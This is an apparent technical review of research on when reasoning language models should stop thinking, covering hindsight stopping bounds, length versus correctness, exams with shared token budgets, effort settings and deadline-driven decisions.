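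Suppose a model has drafted answers to 100 questions and 90 are right. Spending 1,000 tokens to check each draft would correct eight of the ten wrong ones and change nothing else. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, each check adds a penalty of 0.05, while checking every draft raises average accuracy by 0.08. A model that can't tell its right drafts from its wrong ones should therefore always check.

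The check changes nothing in 92 of the 100 cases. Judged against the hindsight optimum, a model that stops as well as possible therefore wastes 92% of its checking tokens.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared where models stop with the best stopping point in hindsight. They had six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, each write 16 reasoning chains for each of 963 questions. They cut every chain about once per 256 tokens, made the model answer 16 times at each cut, and found the earliest cut at which the share of right answers peaked. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.0 points lower than at the peak. Similarly, *DyCon* (2026) found that the right answer first appears a third to two fifths of the way through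 typical chains.

Chance alone can produce such a peak. In a chain with 20 cuts where the forced answer is 60% likely to be right at every cut, thinking neither helps nor hurts. But with 16 forced answers per cut, the best-scoring cut will score about 82% on average, and more than half of the tokens will come after it, so the chain will appear to lose 22 points. When Guan and colleagues used only four of their 16 answers per cut, their two figures rose to 74.7% and 11.1 points. Both figures were still falling between 12 and 16 answers, so they would probably be lower with unlimited sampling.

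More sampling removes this noise but not the advantage of hindsight. A chain that switches among GPQA's four options will often favor the right one at some point, and using the answer key to choose the peak selects that point. Accuracy fell 17.0 points from the peak to the end of the chain on GPQA but only 1.8 points on MATH-500, although a larger share of the tokens came after the peak on MATH-500.

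Guan and colleagues also used the answer key to choose one token limit per question for all 16 chains, so luck in single chains mostly averaged out. The highest accuracy was then about 76%, compared with 72% when chains ended naturally and 81% when the key was used to choose a separate stop for each chain. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing stops chain by chain. It is unknown how much of the gain a rule could capture without the key. The three published methods they tested all fell short of the corresponding accuracy limits.

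In mathematics, cutting chains of reasoning at the best point adds little accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best cut in held-out MATH-500 chains, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. It also saved 39% of the tokens. No rule that only shortens these chains at the same cuts can raise accuracy more. But neither study could detect premature stopping, because both chose among prefixes of chains that had already ended.

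### Why a better rule gives a lower bound

Let $J^*$ be the expected reward of the achievable optimum, $J_m$ the reward from the model's own stopping, and $J_r$ the reward from some other rule that sees only the prefix. Since no such rule can beat $J^*$,

$$J^* - J_m \;\ge\; J_r - J_m.$$

If another stopping rule scores higher than the model's own, the model therefore falls short of the optimum by at least the difference. In the earlier comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, with a penalty of 0.00005 per token, Qwen3-4B scored 0.367 when it ended its own thinking and 0.471 with the rule based on changes in confidence, so it fell short by at least 0.104 per question. That rule depends on the average chain length on each benchmark. The simpler confidence rule, which doesn't use this average, gives a bound of 0.092. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, *OS-Pruner*'s best policy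 gives a bound of about 0.17.

The bound is valid only if the other rule's reward includes the token penalty for its own forced answers and the researcher sets the rule's threshold on different questions from those used to measure the reward. The bound also depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.000001 per token, none of the four rules beat Qwen3-4B's own stopping, so the bound is zero. The model might then be close to optimal, or there might be a better rule that nobody has found yet.

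None of the models was trained with a penalty of 0.00005 per token, so these losses don't mean that training failed. When only correct answers are rewarded, the small DeepSeek models lose at most about two points on MATH-500 by continuing too long, so most of their loss comes from the token penalty.

### Long chains and wrong answers

Longer chains on wrong answers do not by themselves show that a model reasons too much, though researchers often treat them as evidence of it. The pattern can arise because the model writes more on the questions it gets wrong more often. Suppose a model always uses 1,000 tokens on one question and is right 95% of the time, and always uses 10,000 on another and is right 40% of the time. Over equal numbers of attempts at each, its wrong answers average about 9,300 tokens and its right ones about 3,700, even though length is unrelated to correctness on either question.

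Token limits create the same pattern, because a chain that runs out of tokens is long and usually wrong. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among chains that ended on their own. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding declines were 8.6 and 1.1 points.

Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but an optimal stopper's failures can still be longer or shorter than its successes, or the same length. In Wald's coin test, wrong verdicts take exactly as many tosses on average as right ones, because the tester stops at a lead of four, which gives the same odds however long it took to reach. If the tester doesn't know how biased the coin is, long tests come mostly from nearly fair coins and are wrong more often. If the tester may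 also give up, failures can be shorter than successes. Longer failures on the same question are therefore compatible with good stopping, but they suggest that the model rarely gives up when it is getting nowhere.

### People and models on the same problems

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison between people and six open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b. It reanalysed public data from three kinds of problem. H-ARC consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids, and its data cover 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles. INTUIT requires physical and social inferences from short stories, and Cortes tests reasoning about relations. Wang measured effort in seconds for people and in thinking tokens for models.

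Puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer chains from the models, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 on H-ARC. To find out how effort relates to success on a given puzzle, Wang fitted the regression

$$\log t = \beta c + \beta_{\text{LRM}}\,(c \times m) + \text{agent effect} + \text{item effect} + \text{error}.$$

Here $t$ is the duration of an attempt, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The item effect accounts for some puzzles taking everyone longer, and the agent effect accounts for differences in average duration between solvers. Taking logarithms makes seconds and tokens comparable because the regression then compares proportional differences.

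On H-ARC, $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ was −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50), which means the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people. In separate fits, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while successful model chains were about 21% shorter than failed ones. The human difference almost disappears without the item effects, because people finish easy puzzles faster and solve them more often.

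People who gave up early account for part of the human pattern. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Adjusting for the number of edits halved the relation between success and time. The models' failed reasoning chains contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", than their successful ones, even after adjusting for length.

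The INTUIT results were in the same direction, with an interaction of −0.41, but the Cortes results were mixed. When Wang fitted the models on their own, their successful chains were longer than their failed ones, as they were for people. When the fit combined both groups on 58 shared problems, the sign for models reversed and the interaction was −0.97. The much larger human sample dominates the item effects in the combined fit, and each model made only five to eight errors. Because the sign depends on the comparison, the Cortes results are weak evidence in either direction.

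The data also contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so the result for models compares different models on the same puzzle. It doesn't show that a single model's longer attempts at a puzzle fail more often than its shorter ones. The human data have no participant identifiers, so we can't rule out that keen or skilled people are more likely both to persist and to succeed. The models also failed in most of their H-ARC attempts. QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 puzzles wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 got 237 of 298 wrong.

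Even if the difference is real, it need not mean that people stop better. People spend their own time on further effort, while a model rewarded only for correctness loses nothing by continuing, so it should persist with even a tiny chance of success. Wang considers such differences in reward as one possible explanation and proposes an experiment that could measure what persistence achieves. Researchers would randomly assign token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and see how accuracy changes. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the persistence that leads to long failures would also be producing extra correct answers.

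### Choosing a method

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models limit their thinking when they aren't rewarded for doing so. In their task, the model sees several trials, each giving the values of a set of on-off variables and an output. The output depends on exactly two of the variables through a known logical function, such as AND, and the model must identify the pair. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time, eliminating pairs that don't fit.

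The benefit of elimination depends on the function. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If eight variables are on and the output is positive, 28 pairs remain under AND, which requires both members to be on, and 64 remain under XOR, which requires exactly one to be on. Elimination requires keeping track of many pairs at once, so it should be most attractive when there are many pairs and each trial rules out many of them.

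The researchers gave 3,000 such problems to DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and the ordinary versions of both models, and had another language model classify the method in each response. All four models used elimination more often as the number of variables grew. They used it less for XOR and its negation, and the Qwen models almost never used it for those two. The reasoning models' accuracy stayed close to perfect, and their responses grew longer with the number of variables and trials.

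Hu, Roshan and Varma conclude that efficient use of computation can emerge without a reward for saving it. Their experiment shows that the models adapt their method to the problem, but not how close their stopping decisions are to optimal, because it sets no penalty for using tokens and doesn't test whether a model stops once it has identified the pair. Rewarding correctness alone could also lead models to use elimination, if testing 120 pairs one by one creates more chances for a mistake. Longer responses to larger problems aren't evidence of efficiency either, because even an inefficient method takes longer when there is more to check.

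### Excessive reasoning on easy questions

The evidence that models waste tokens on easy questions is stronger, because it doesn't depend on hindsight about single reasoning chains. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 domains and on hard reasoning problems. Thinking models often used hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without answering them better on average, while non-thinking models reasoned too little on the hard problems. No model did well at both saving tokens on simple questions and reasoning enough on hard ones.

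How much this waste matters depends on the penalty per token. At 0.00005 per token, 500 useless tokens on an easy question lower the reward by 0.025, while a failed chain of 20,000 tokens on a competition problem lowers it by 1, as much as a right answer adds. Easy questions may be far more common in use, but each one contributes little to the total penalty.

One cause of excessive reasoning seems to be a first guess that disagrees with the answer the model reaches by reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 immediate answers to each question and compared them with the reasoned answer. In three models on three sets of questions, chains were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the two disagreed more. In the cases the researchers examined more closely, the model first reached an answer after about the same number of tokens in both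 halves, so the extra length came afterwards.

Checking a result that conflicts with a model's first guess makes sense if such guesses are usually right. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common immediate answer was right on only 3.3% of the problems, and the two other models' most common immediate answers were all wrong. A conflict with one of these guesses is therefore almost no reason to doubt a result.

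To test for a causal link, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input as soon as its reasoning had produced an answer. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this cut the text after that point by 31% to 53%. On AIME 2024, the average response fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, and the model solved 20 of the 30 problems instead of 19. On two letter-counting tasks, accuracy fell by about half a point. Because the method needs no answer key, saving about 3,100 tokens on AIME is a real improvement under any positive penalty per token. However, deleting the question changes the reasoning as well as the stopping point.

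### Abandoned lines of thought on hard questions

A long chain of thought can contain many short attempts. Each attempt is its own stopping problem, in which the model either continues or tries a different approach, so it can give up on every approach too early and still think for too long overall. Yue Wang and colleagues called giving up too early "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). Guo and two co-authors describe it as abandoning promising lines of reasoning too soon.

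Hard problems have more dead ends, and a solver should change approach when it reaches one. Frequent changes of approach are therefore not enough to show that a model gives up too early. Showing that requires continuing from the point where the model abandoned an approach and measuring how often this leads to the right answer.

Some models also shorten their reasoning on the hardest problems. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes experiments by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning chains grew longer as puzzles became more complex, then shortened as complexity increased further, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Stopping early could be correct if each token carries a penalty, since a model with no realistic chance of solving the problem should stop at once. If the reward depends only on correctness,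 stopping early is a mistake whenever further thinking had any chance of helping.

On some problems that chance is small. Guo's paper tests twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state exactly, such as a sequence of rearrangements. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 78% of ten-step puzzles and 34% of 30-step puzzles. Encouraging models to think longer added 0.8 points. On the main puzzle set, letting them run programs raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%. The paper attributes the failures to extended reasoning, but puzzles with more steps are also harder, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that a shorter chain of thought would have done better on any of them. The results do suggest that the best time to stop unaided thinking depends on whether a tool is available.

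### Making models think for longer

One way to look for premature stopping is to make a model keep reasoning after it would have stopped. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small DeepSeek models. Whenever a model tried to write the token that ends its thinking, a program replaced it with "Wait" and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on each of three mathematics benchmarks.

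The curve's rise doesn't prove that the model had stopped too soon, because the curve combines extended chains with chains that the program had cut short. Its fall shows that repeated extension does harm, but not that long chains are harmful when the model produces them without being extended. A model that has finished and then reads "Wait" again and again is in a situation that was rare in its training, and the word suggests a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that small models' answers generally improved when the models continued without such prompting.

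Ghosal and colleagues explain both parts of the curve by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve whose centre lies a distance $D$ from the best answer, and the reward follows another bell curve around that best answer. If the two curves have variances $\sigma_\pi^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is highest when

$$\sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2 = D^2.$$

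Up to that point, more spread helps because answers reach the rewarded region more often. Beyond it, most answers miss. The researchers therefore argue that the early gains from longer thinking are an illusion. That is hard to accept for mathematics, where a near miss earns nothing and random spread would rarely land on the right number among countless wrong ones. The gains there more likely come from the model correcting its mistakes.

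Variation in the answers better explains the decline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became more varied with each extension, much as Nohara and colleagues found after training for longer responses. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a majority vote over several independent chains achieved up to 22% higher accuracy than one extended chain. A model near the end of its thinking may therefore do better to start again than to stop or continue.

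In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used tasks designed to mislead to test whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy in larger models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, the model must count the fruits in a question that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer.

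To measure the effect of length, the researchers first asked for different amounts of thinking. Separately, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. On fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest, but it showed no such drop when the researchers varied the amount of thinking they requested.

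Testing the effect of more thinking requires varying how much thinking the model is asked to do. Comparing longer and shorter responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but a response may be long because its reasoning became confused. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini solved more when asked to think more, even though their longer responses to a given puzzle were less often right.

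Both methods found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit questions declined with longer thinking, so longer thinking probably did cause errors there. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and o3 improved with more thinking on a version of the counting task that included distracting computer code. Longer thinking seems to cause harm only under particular conditions, such as when there is irrelevant material that the model keeps trying to use.

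### Current frontier models

The studies that force answers partway through a chain of thought all used open models, mostly small ones, because the method requires control over the text the model continues from. For the leading proprietary models, researchers usually compare average accuracy at different effort settings. This comparison can show whether more thinking is worth the extra compute on average, but not whether the model stops at the right point in a particular chain.

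Results from 2026 differ greatly between tasks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right dictionary sense of a word. Going from the lowest to the highest effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% and lowered Grok 4.3's from 93.1% to 92.9%. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%. A strong model can gain little here because few of its answers are wrong.

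Gains from further reasoning can also be small when accuracy is low. On the 85 visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which people do far better than models, GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly 100 times the cost per question. Claude Fable 5 gained nothing from 31 times the spending. The models erred because they failed to extract the right details from the image, and further reasoning in words did little to fix this. At almost any token price, the best policy on such a task is to stop early or use a different method.

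In other cases, a small amount of thinking greatly improves accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 20.1% with minimal reasoning and 41.4% with an average of 477 thinking tokens. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, those tokens subtract 0.024 from the score, while the accuracy gain adds 0.213. An immediate answer can therefore be premature even when the question is short and looks simple.

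The newest models can also miss large gains at their default settings. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests scientific judgement in AI agents that run experiments. On its 66 held-out tasks, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, though this took many more tokens. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored low. The Claude 5.5 models' default amount of thinking was too small for anyone who values a right answer on these tasks more than the extra tokens.

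## Whether models respond to stated prices, point values and deadlines

An optimal stopping rule depends on the penalty for further effort, the value of a right answer and the time left. A length penalty trains a model on one tradeoff between tokens and right answers, but the people who later use the model may value them quite differently. They can state their own values in the prompt or change the model's effort setting, and the model may or may not adjust how long it thinks.

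Solving a stopping problem described in a prompt is a different ability from knowing when to stop thinking about that prompt. For example, a model asked whether a laboratory should take another measurement could give the correct answer after 20,000 tokens of thinking when 500 would have been enough.

### Points under a shared token budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems to solve within one token budget. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The researchers showed each model all the problems, their point values and the budget, and told it to get the highest total score. The model could work in any order and skip problems. If its thinking reached the budget, a program cut it off and prompted it for its answers in a separate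 turn, which didn't count against the budget.

A shared budget gives each token an opportunity cost, because a token spent on one question is no longer available for another. Let $A_i(t)$ be the chance of a right answer to question $i$ after $t$ tokens, and let $v_i$ be its point value. If the gains on each question shrink as thinking goes on, the best division of the budget satisfies

$$v_i A_i'(t_i) = \mu$$

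for every question that gets any tokens, where $A_i'$ is the rate at which the chance rises. The last token then earns the same number of points, $\mu$, on all of these questions. This number works as a token price, except that nobody states it. The model has to infer it from what the other questions could earn.

Suppose tokens spent on other questions would earn 2 points per 1,000. Spending another 1,000 tokens on a 10-point question is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. On a 15-point question the required gain is about 13 percentage points, and on a 1-point question no gain is large enough. As more questions compete for the same budget, $\mu$ rises and the model should require a larger gain before spending more tokens on a question.

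To see how many tokens each question received, Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought at its question labels, such as "Q3", and counted the tokens between them. The table shows average rank correlations. For the first row, each question had a random value between 1 and 15 points.

| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
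| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in its printed order and spent fewer tokens on later questions. A model that ignored the budget would produce much the same figures, because it would work at its usual pace until the program cut it off, leaving the remaining questions untouched. A longer exam would have more of these. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on an average of 4.5 questions in the 10-question exams and 4.7 in the 20-question exams. The stronger correlation with position in long exams is therefore a sign that models don't ration their tokens, rather than that they prefer early questions.

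The zero correlation with point value in the shortest exams is weaker evidence than it seems that models ignore point values. With enough tokens for every question, even an ideal test-taker would have no reason to favour the questions worth more points. The correlation should rise as tokens become scarce, and it did, but only to 0.11. At the exam length that gave 0.11, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the three Qwen3 models and about zero for both versions of DeepSeek-V4.

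In one version of the exams, easy questions carried the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower when the hard, low-value questions came first than when the easy ones did. They still worked largely in the printed order and used up the budget on questions worth few points.

The open models did better on this test, and their results suggest that point values have some effect. Two exams put the hardest questions first and differed only in their point values. The correlation between Qwen3-32B's order of work and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions carried the most points, and −0.25 when easy ones did. The correlation also fell for the other four open models, though barely for the smallest. The abstract describes models as insensitive to value, which is a little too strong for exams where the valuable questions are also easy.

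Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models chose the questions that earned the most points per token. To rank the questions this way, they gave each model every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens and counted failures as zero. In the 10-question exams with random point values, 59% of the questions that a model worked on were among the best by this ranking, exactly as many as a random choice would give, while 76% were among the first in the exam. The models used about a third of all their tokens on questions they had failed even with the larger token limit. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model can't be sure in advance which questions it will fail.

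A simple alternative is to divide the budget equally and give each question its own prompt. With 20 questions, all seven models scored higher this way, by 5.0 points on average, but with five questions the shared budget was better by 2.6 points. Separate prompts also remove any confusion from seeing many problems at once, so poor rationing may not explain the whole gain with 20 questions.

Telling the models to plan helped them reach more questions but not choose better ones. In one version, the prompt included a warning that questions might differ in difficulty and required reasoning, and an instruction to plan spending to maximize the score. In the 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions on which the open models did substantial work from 40% to 54%. They followed the printed order almost as closely as before, and the correlation between tokens and point value fell from 0.16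 to 0.08. A hint that they could skip expensive questions raised the share only to 45%.

The pattern was even clearer in exams on predicting the output of short computer programs. The budget of 3,000 tokens covered about three typical questions, so a good strategy would have been to answer the three or so most valuable ones. Four models instead followed the printed order almost perfectly (correlation 0.99), and their token use was almost uncorrelated with point value (0.02).

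### Payments and token prices in the prompt

An exam budget implies a price for thinking without stating it. A direct test would state the price, for example by telling the model that it earns ten points for a right answer and loses one point for every 1,000 tokens of thinking. Asking the same questions at several prices would show whether chains get shorter as the price rises, and whether the model cuts thinking where more of it would help little. Varying the penalty for a wrong answer would show whether the model checks more when the penalty is larger.

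Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. One prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promised bonus and 68.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

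Reasoning models can adjust their effort, since they can write ten tokens or ten thousand before answering. They are therefore an exception to Belotti and colleagues' explanation that language models have no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed computational process. The study reports accuracy for each prompt but not token use, so the models may have thought longer for the bonus without getting more answers right. They also had little room to respond to the bonus, because every prompt already asked for the greatest possible accuracy and the program counted any response over 2,048 tokens, including thinking, as wrong.

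### Effort settings and adaptive thinking

Commercial developers offer an effort setting, which is a more direct control than prompt wording. Each request can specify a level, typically from "low" to "max". Many current models combine this setting with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the company's documentation, describes five levels for its Claude models:

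| Effort level | Effect on thinking |
|---|---|
| low | Keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks |
| medium | Moderate thinking, with none for some simple queries |
| high | Thinking on most requests that benefit from it, and deep reasoning on complex ones |
| xhigh | More frequent and deeper thinking than high |
| max | The most frequent and deepest thinking, with no limit on length |

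The default effort level is high on most Claude models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic recommends using the effort setting to control the depth of thinking wherever adaptive thinking is available. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also offers Claude and describes the effort level as "soft guidance" in *Adaptive thinking*. The level therefore changes how readily the model thinks, but it doesn't cap the number of tokens or state a price per token, and the model still ends the thinking itself.

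Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that effort settings with similar names can work in quite different ways. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the instructions, whereas Qwen3's thinking budget works by interrupting the chain of thought. DeepSeek-V4 learned its effort levels from several specialist models, each trained with a different length penalty. Kimi K3's training penalized responses that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, comes closest to using a price. Its reinforcement learning used a continuous effort value together with a cost per token, so changing the effort should act roughly like changing the token price.

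### Whether an effort setting works like a token price

An optimal stopper thinks longer when the token price is lower, but mainly where thinking can still help. As shown earlier, a prefix that is 99% likely to be right justifies at most 200 more tokens on average at a price of 0.00005. Cutting the price to a fifth raises this limit to only 1,000 tokens, while a prefix that is 60% likely to be right could justify up to 40,000. If the 99% prefix had already taken thousands of tokens, a setting that multiplied all thinking by five would add far more tokens than its limit allows.

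Sun and colleagues looked for this difference in eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling. They used mathematics and science questions and two sets of longer tasks in which the model works as an agent on a computer. To separate higher spending from better results, they compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. They conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that adapts to the task.

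Part of this increase would occur even with ideal stopping, because it is only clear in hindsight that the shorter attempt was enough. In Wald's coin test, raising the penalty for a mistake from 100 tosses to 500 makes the average test about 60% longer, although 96.7% of verdicts were already right at the lower penalty. An optimal tester therefore also tosses more in cases that it would have got right anyway. A large ratio can also reflect a small absolute increase if the shortest attempt used almost nothing.

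The researchers labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' work and counted those that checked a result. Among command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Among those it failed at both levels, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. Most of the added checking thus went to tasks the model also solved without it, though a failing agent may have produced less to check.

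An agent's effort setting affects how many model calls it makes, as well as how long it thinks in each one. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it always solved, GPT-5.6-sol went from 14.7 calls per task to 28.4 as effort rose, and each call had to process the growing record of earlier steps. Turning thinking off can also increase the number of calls. On tasks that it solved at every level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without thinking and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without thinking cost 4.58 times as much. A price on thinking tokens alone would therefore steer such an agent badly, because thinking can save more expensive steps later.

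Higher effort improves accuracy on harder questions. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.3% of AIME 2026 problems at low effort and 97.3% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues therefore asked whether models could choose the right effort level from the task description before starting work. The models' choices were not consistently better than random assignment.

Results were better when the model started at the lowest level and moved to the highest only after an outside check failed. GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of the command-line tasks this way, compared with 83.0% at its highest tested level alone, and costs fell by 17.4%. Some of the gain comes from having a second attempt, which the fixed setting doesn't get. The procedure also needs a reliable way to recognize a wrong answer, which many questions don't have.

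The comparison on AIME 2026 in *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) doesn't test whether effort works like a price, because both of its conditions should have produced the same behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all 30 problems five times with effort explicitly set to high and five times with the setting left out, but the documented default for this model is also high. Explicit high effort cost about one cent more per call (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents), and accuracy was 1.3 points higher (interval −2.7 to +4.7). The request with explicit high effort always came first in each pair, which could have affected the costs.

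Moon's data are more useful for showing how much the model's own decision varies at one setting. On one problem, all five calls without an explicit setting gave the same wrong answer at a cost of $0.00065 each, too little for substantial thinking. With effort set to high, some calls gave equally cheap wrong answers, and one gave the right answer at a cost of $0.39. In most calls, adaptive thinking produced little or no thinking on a problem the model could solve. One success doesn't show how often longer thinking would have worked, but anyone who valued the answer at several dollars would have wanted the model to think longer.

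### Thinking against a deadline

Token costs don't include the time a person spends waiting. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, which raised GPT-5.6-sol's cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62 on the software tasks it always solved. Counting this time raises the cost of each token by a roughly constant amount. Under a hard deadline, by contrast, thinking longer adds no cost until the deadline passes, when the answer loses all its value.

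Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied deadlines with simulated laboratory decisions. The model sees one to five noisy measurements of a sample of optical fibre or tiny semiconductor crystals, and accepts or rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns about 0. The simulation's probabilities are known, so a program can calculate the exact chance $p$ that the sample is good. Accepting is best if $p$ is above one half. A decision's regret is the best action's expected reward minus the decision's own.

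In the first experiment, the model could also ask to continue measuring or adjusting the process. The prompt gave the duration of every action and a cutoff time, so the model could work out that there was no time left for either. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 over 1,200 decisions with thinking turned off and 0.057 with thinking at low effort. Medium and high effort brought no further detectable improvement.

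Most of the improvement came from the stopping problem in the prompt. Without thinking, Haiku often asked to continue when it should have accepted the sample, and these errors accounted for 0.189 of the 0.268. With thinking, they accounted for 0.043. The model got better at recognizing that the laboratory had to stop by spending longer on its own reasoning. The result doesn't show whether the model ended that reasoning at the right time, because regret doesn't include how long an answer takes.

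Barazandeh and colleagues tested the second ability with a deadline. Haiku made 1,200 new decisions in which it could only accept or reject, and the prompt allowed 60 seconds. They recorded when each answer arrived, then calculated what would have happened with a deadline of 2.1 seconds if the laboratory rejected every sample whose answer came late. About 45% of the thinking answers would have arrived in time. On average, these were worth 0.051 more than rejecting, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251 more.

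The difference arises because the model used adaptive thinking. It used no thinking tokens for 96.1% of the answers that arrived in time and a median of 225 for the late ones. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth the most, 0.526 on average, but none met the deadline. A good decision may also have mattered more in these cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

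Reporting average quality and average speed separately is misleading here because late answers were worth more than on-time ones. The thinking answers were worth 0.1605 on average, and multiplying that by the 45.25% on-time rate gives a delivered value of $0.4525 \times 0.1605 = 0.073$. But the on-time answers averaged only 0.0509, so the actual delivered value was $0.4525 \times 0.0509 = 0.023$, less than half of what Haiku delivered with thinking turned off. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, but thinking did slightly better than no thinking, by a margin that could be due to chance.

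These late answers were not stopping mistakes, because the prompt had allowed a full minute. To see whether models adapt, the researchers put the real deadline in the prompt for 240 other decisions. With a 2.1-second deadline, stating it changed the value Haiku delivered by +0.012 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.048). For Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, the change was +0.019 (−0.004 to 0.043). Neither change is clearly different from zero.

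This test was too small to be conclusive for Haiku. On the full set of 480 decisions from which these came, turning thinking off raised the value delivered within 2.1 seconds from 0.062 to 0.097. A model that adapted by skipping its thinking could have gained about 0.035, which lies inside the interval. The result for Opus is more informative. Its answers were worth 0.454 with no deadline but only 0.047 within 2.1 seconds, so even a gain at the top of the interval would recover little of the loss.

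A model can't easily meet a deadline in seconds, because it has no clock while it generates text and no information about the server's speed. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The number of tokens that fit within a 45-second deadline fell from about 1,500 to 600, and the share of thinking-mode answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A model that had learned the token limit at the lower load would have overestimated it at the higher one.

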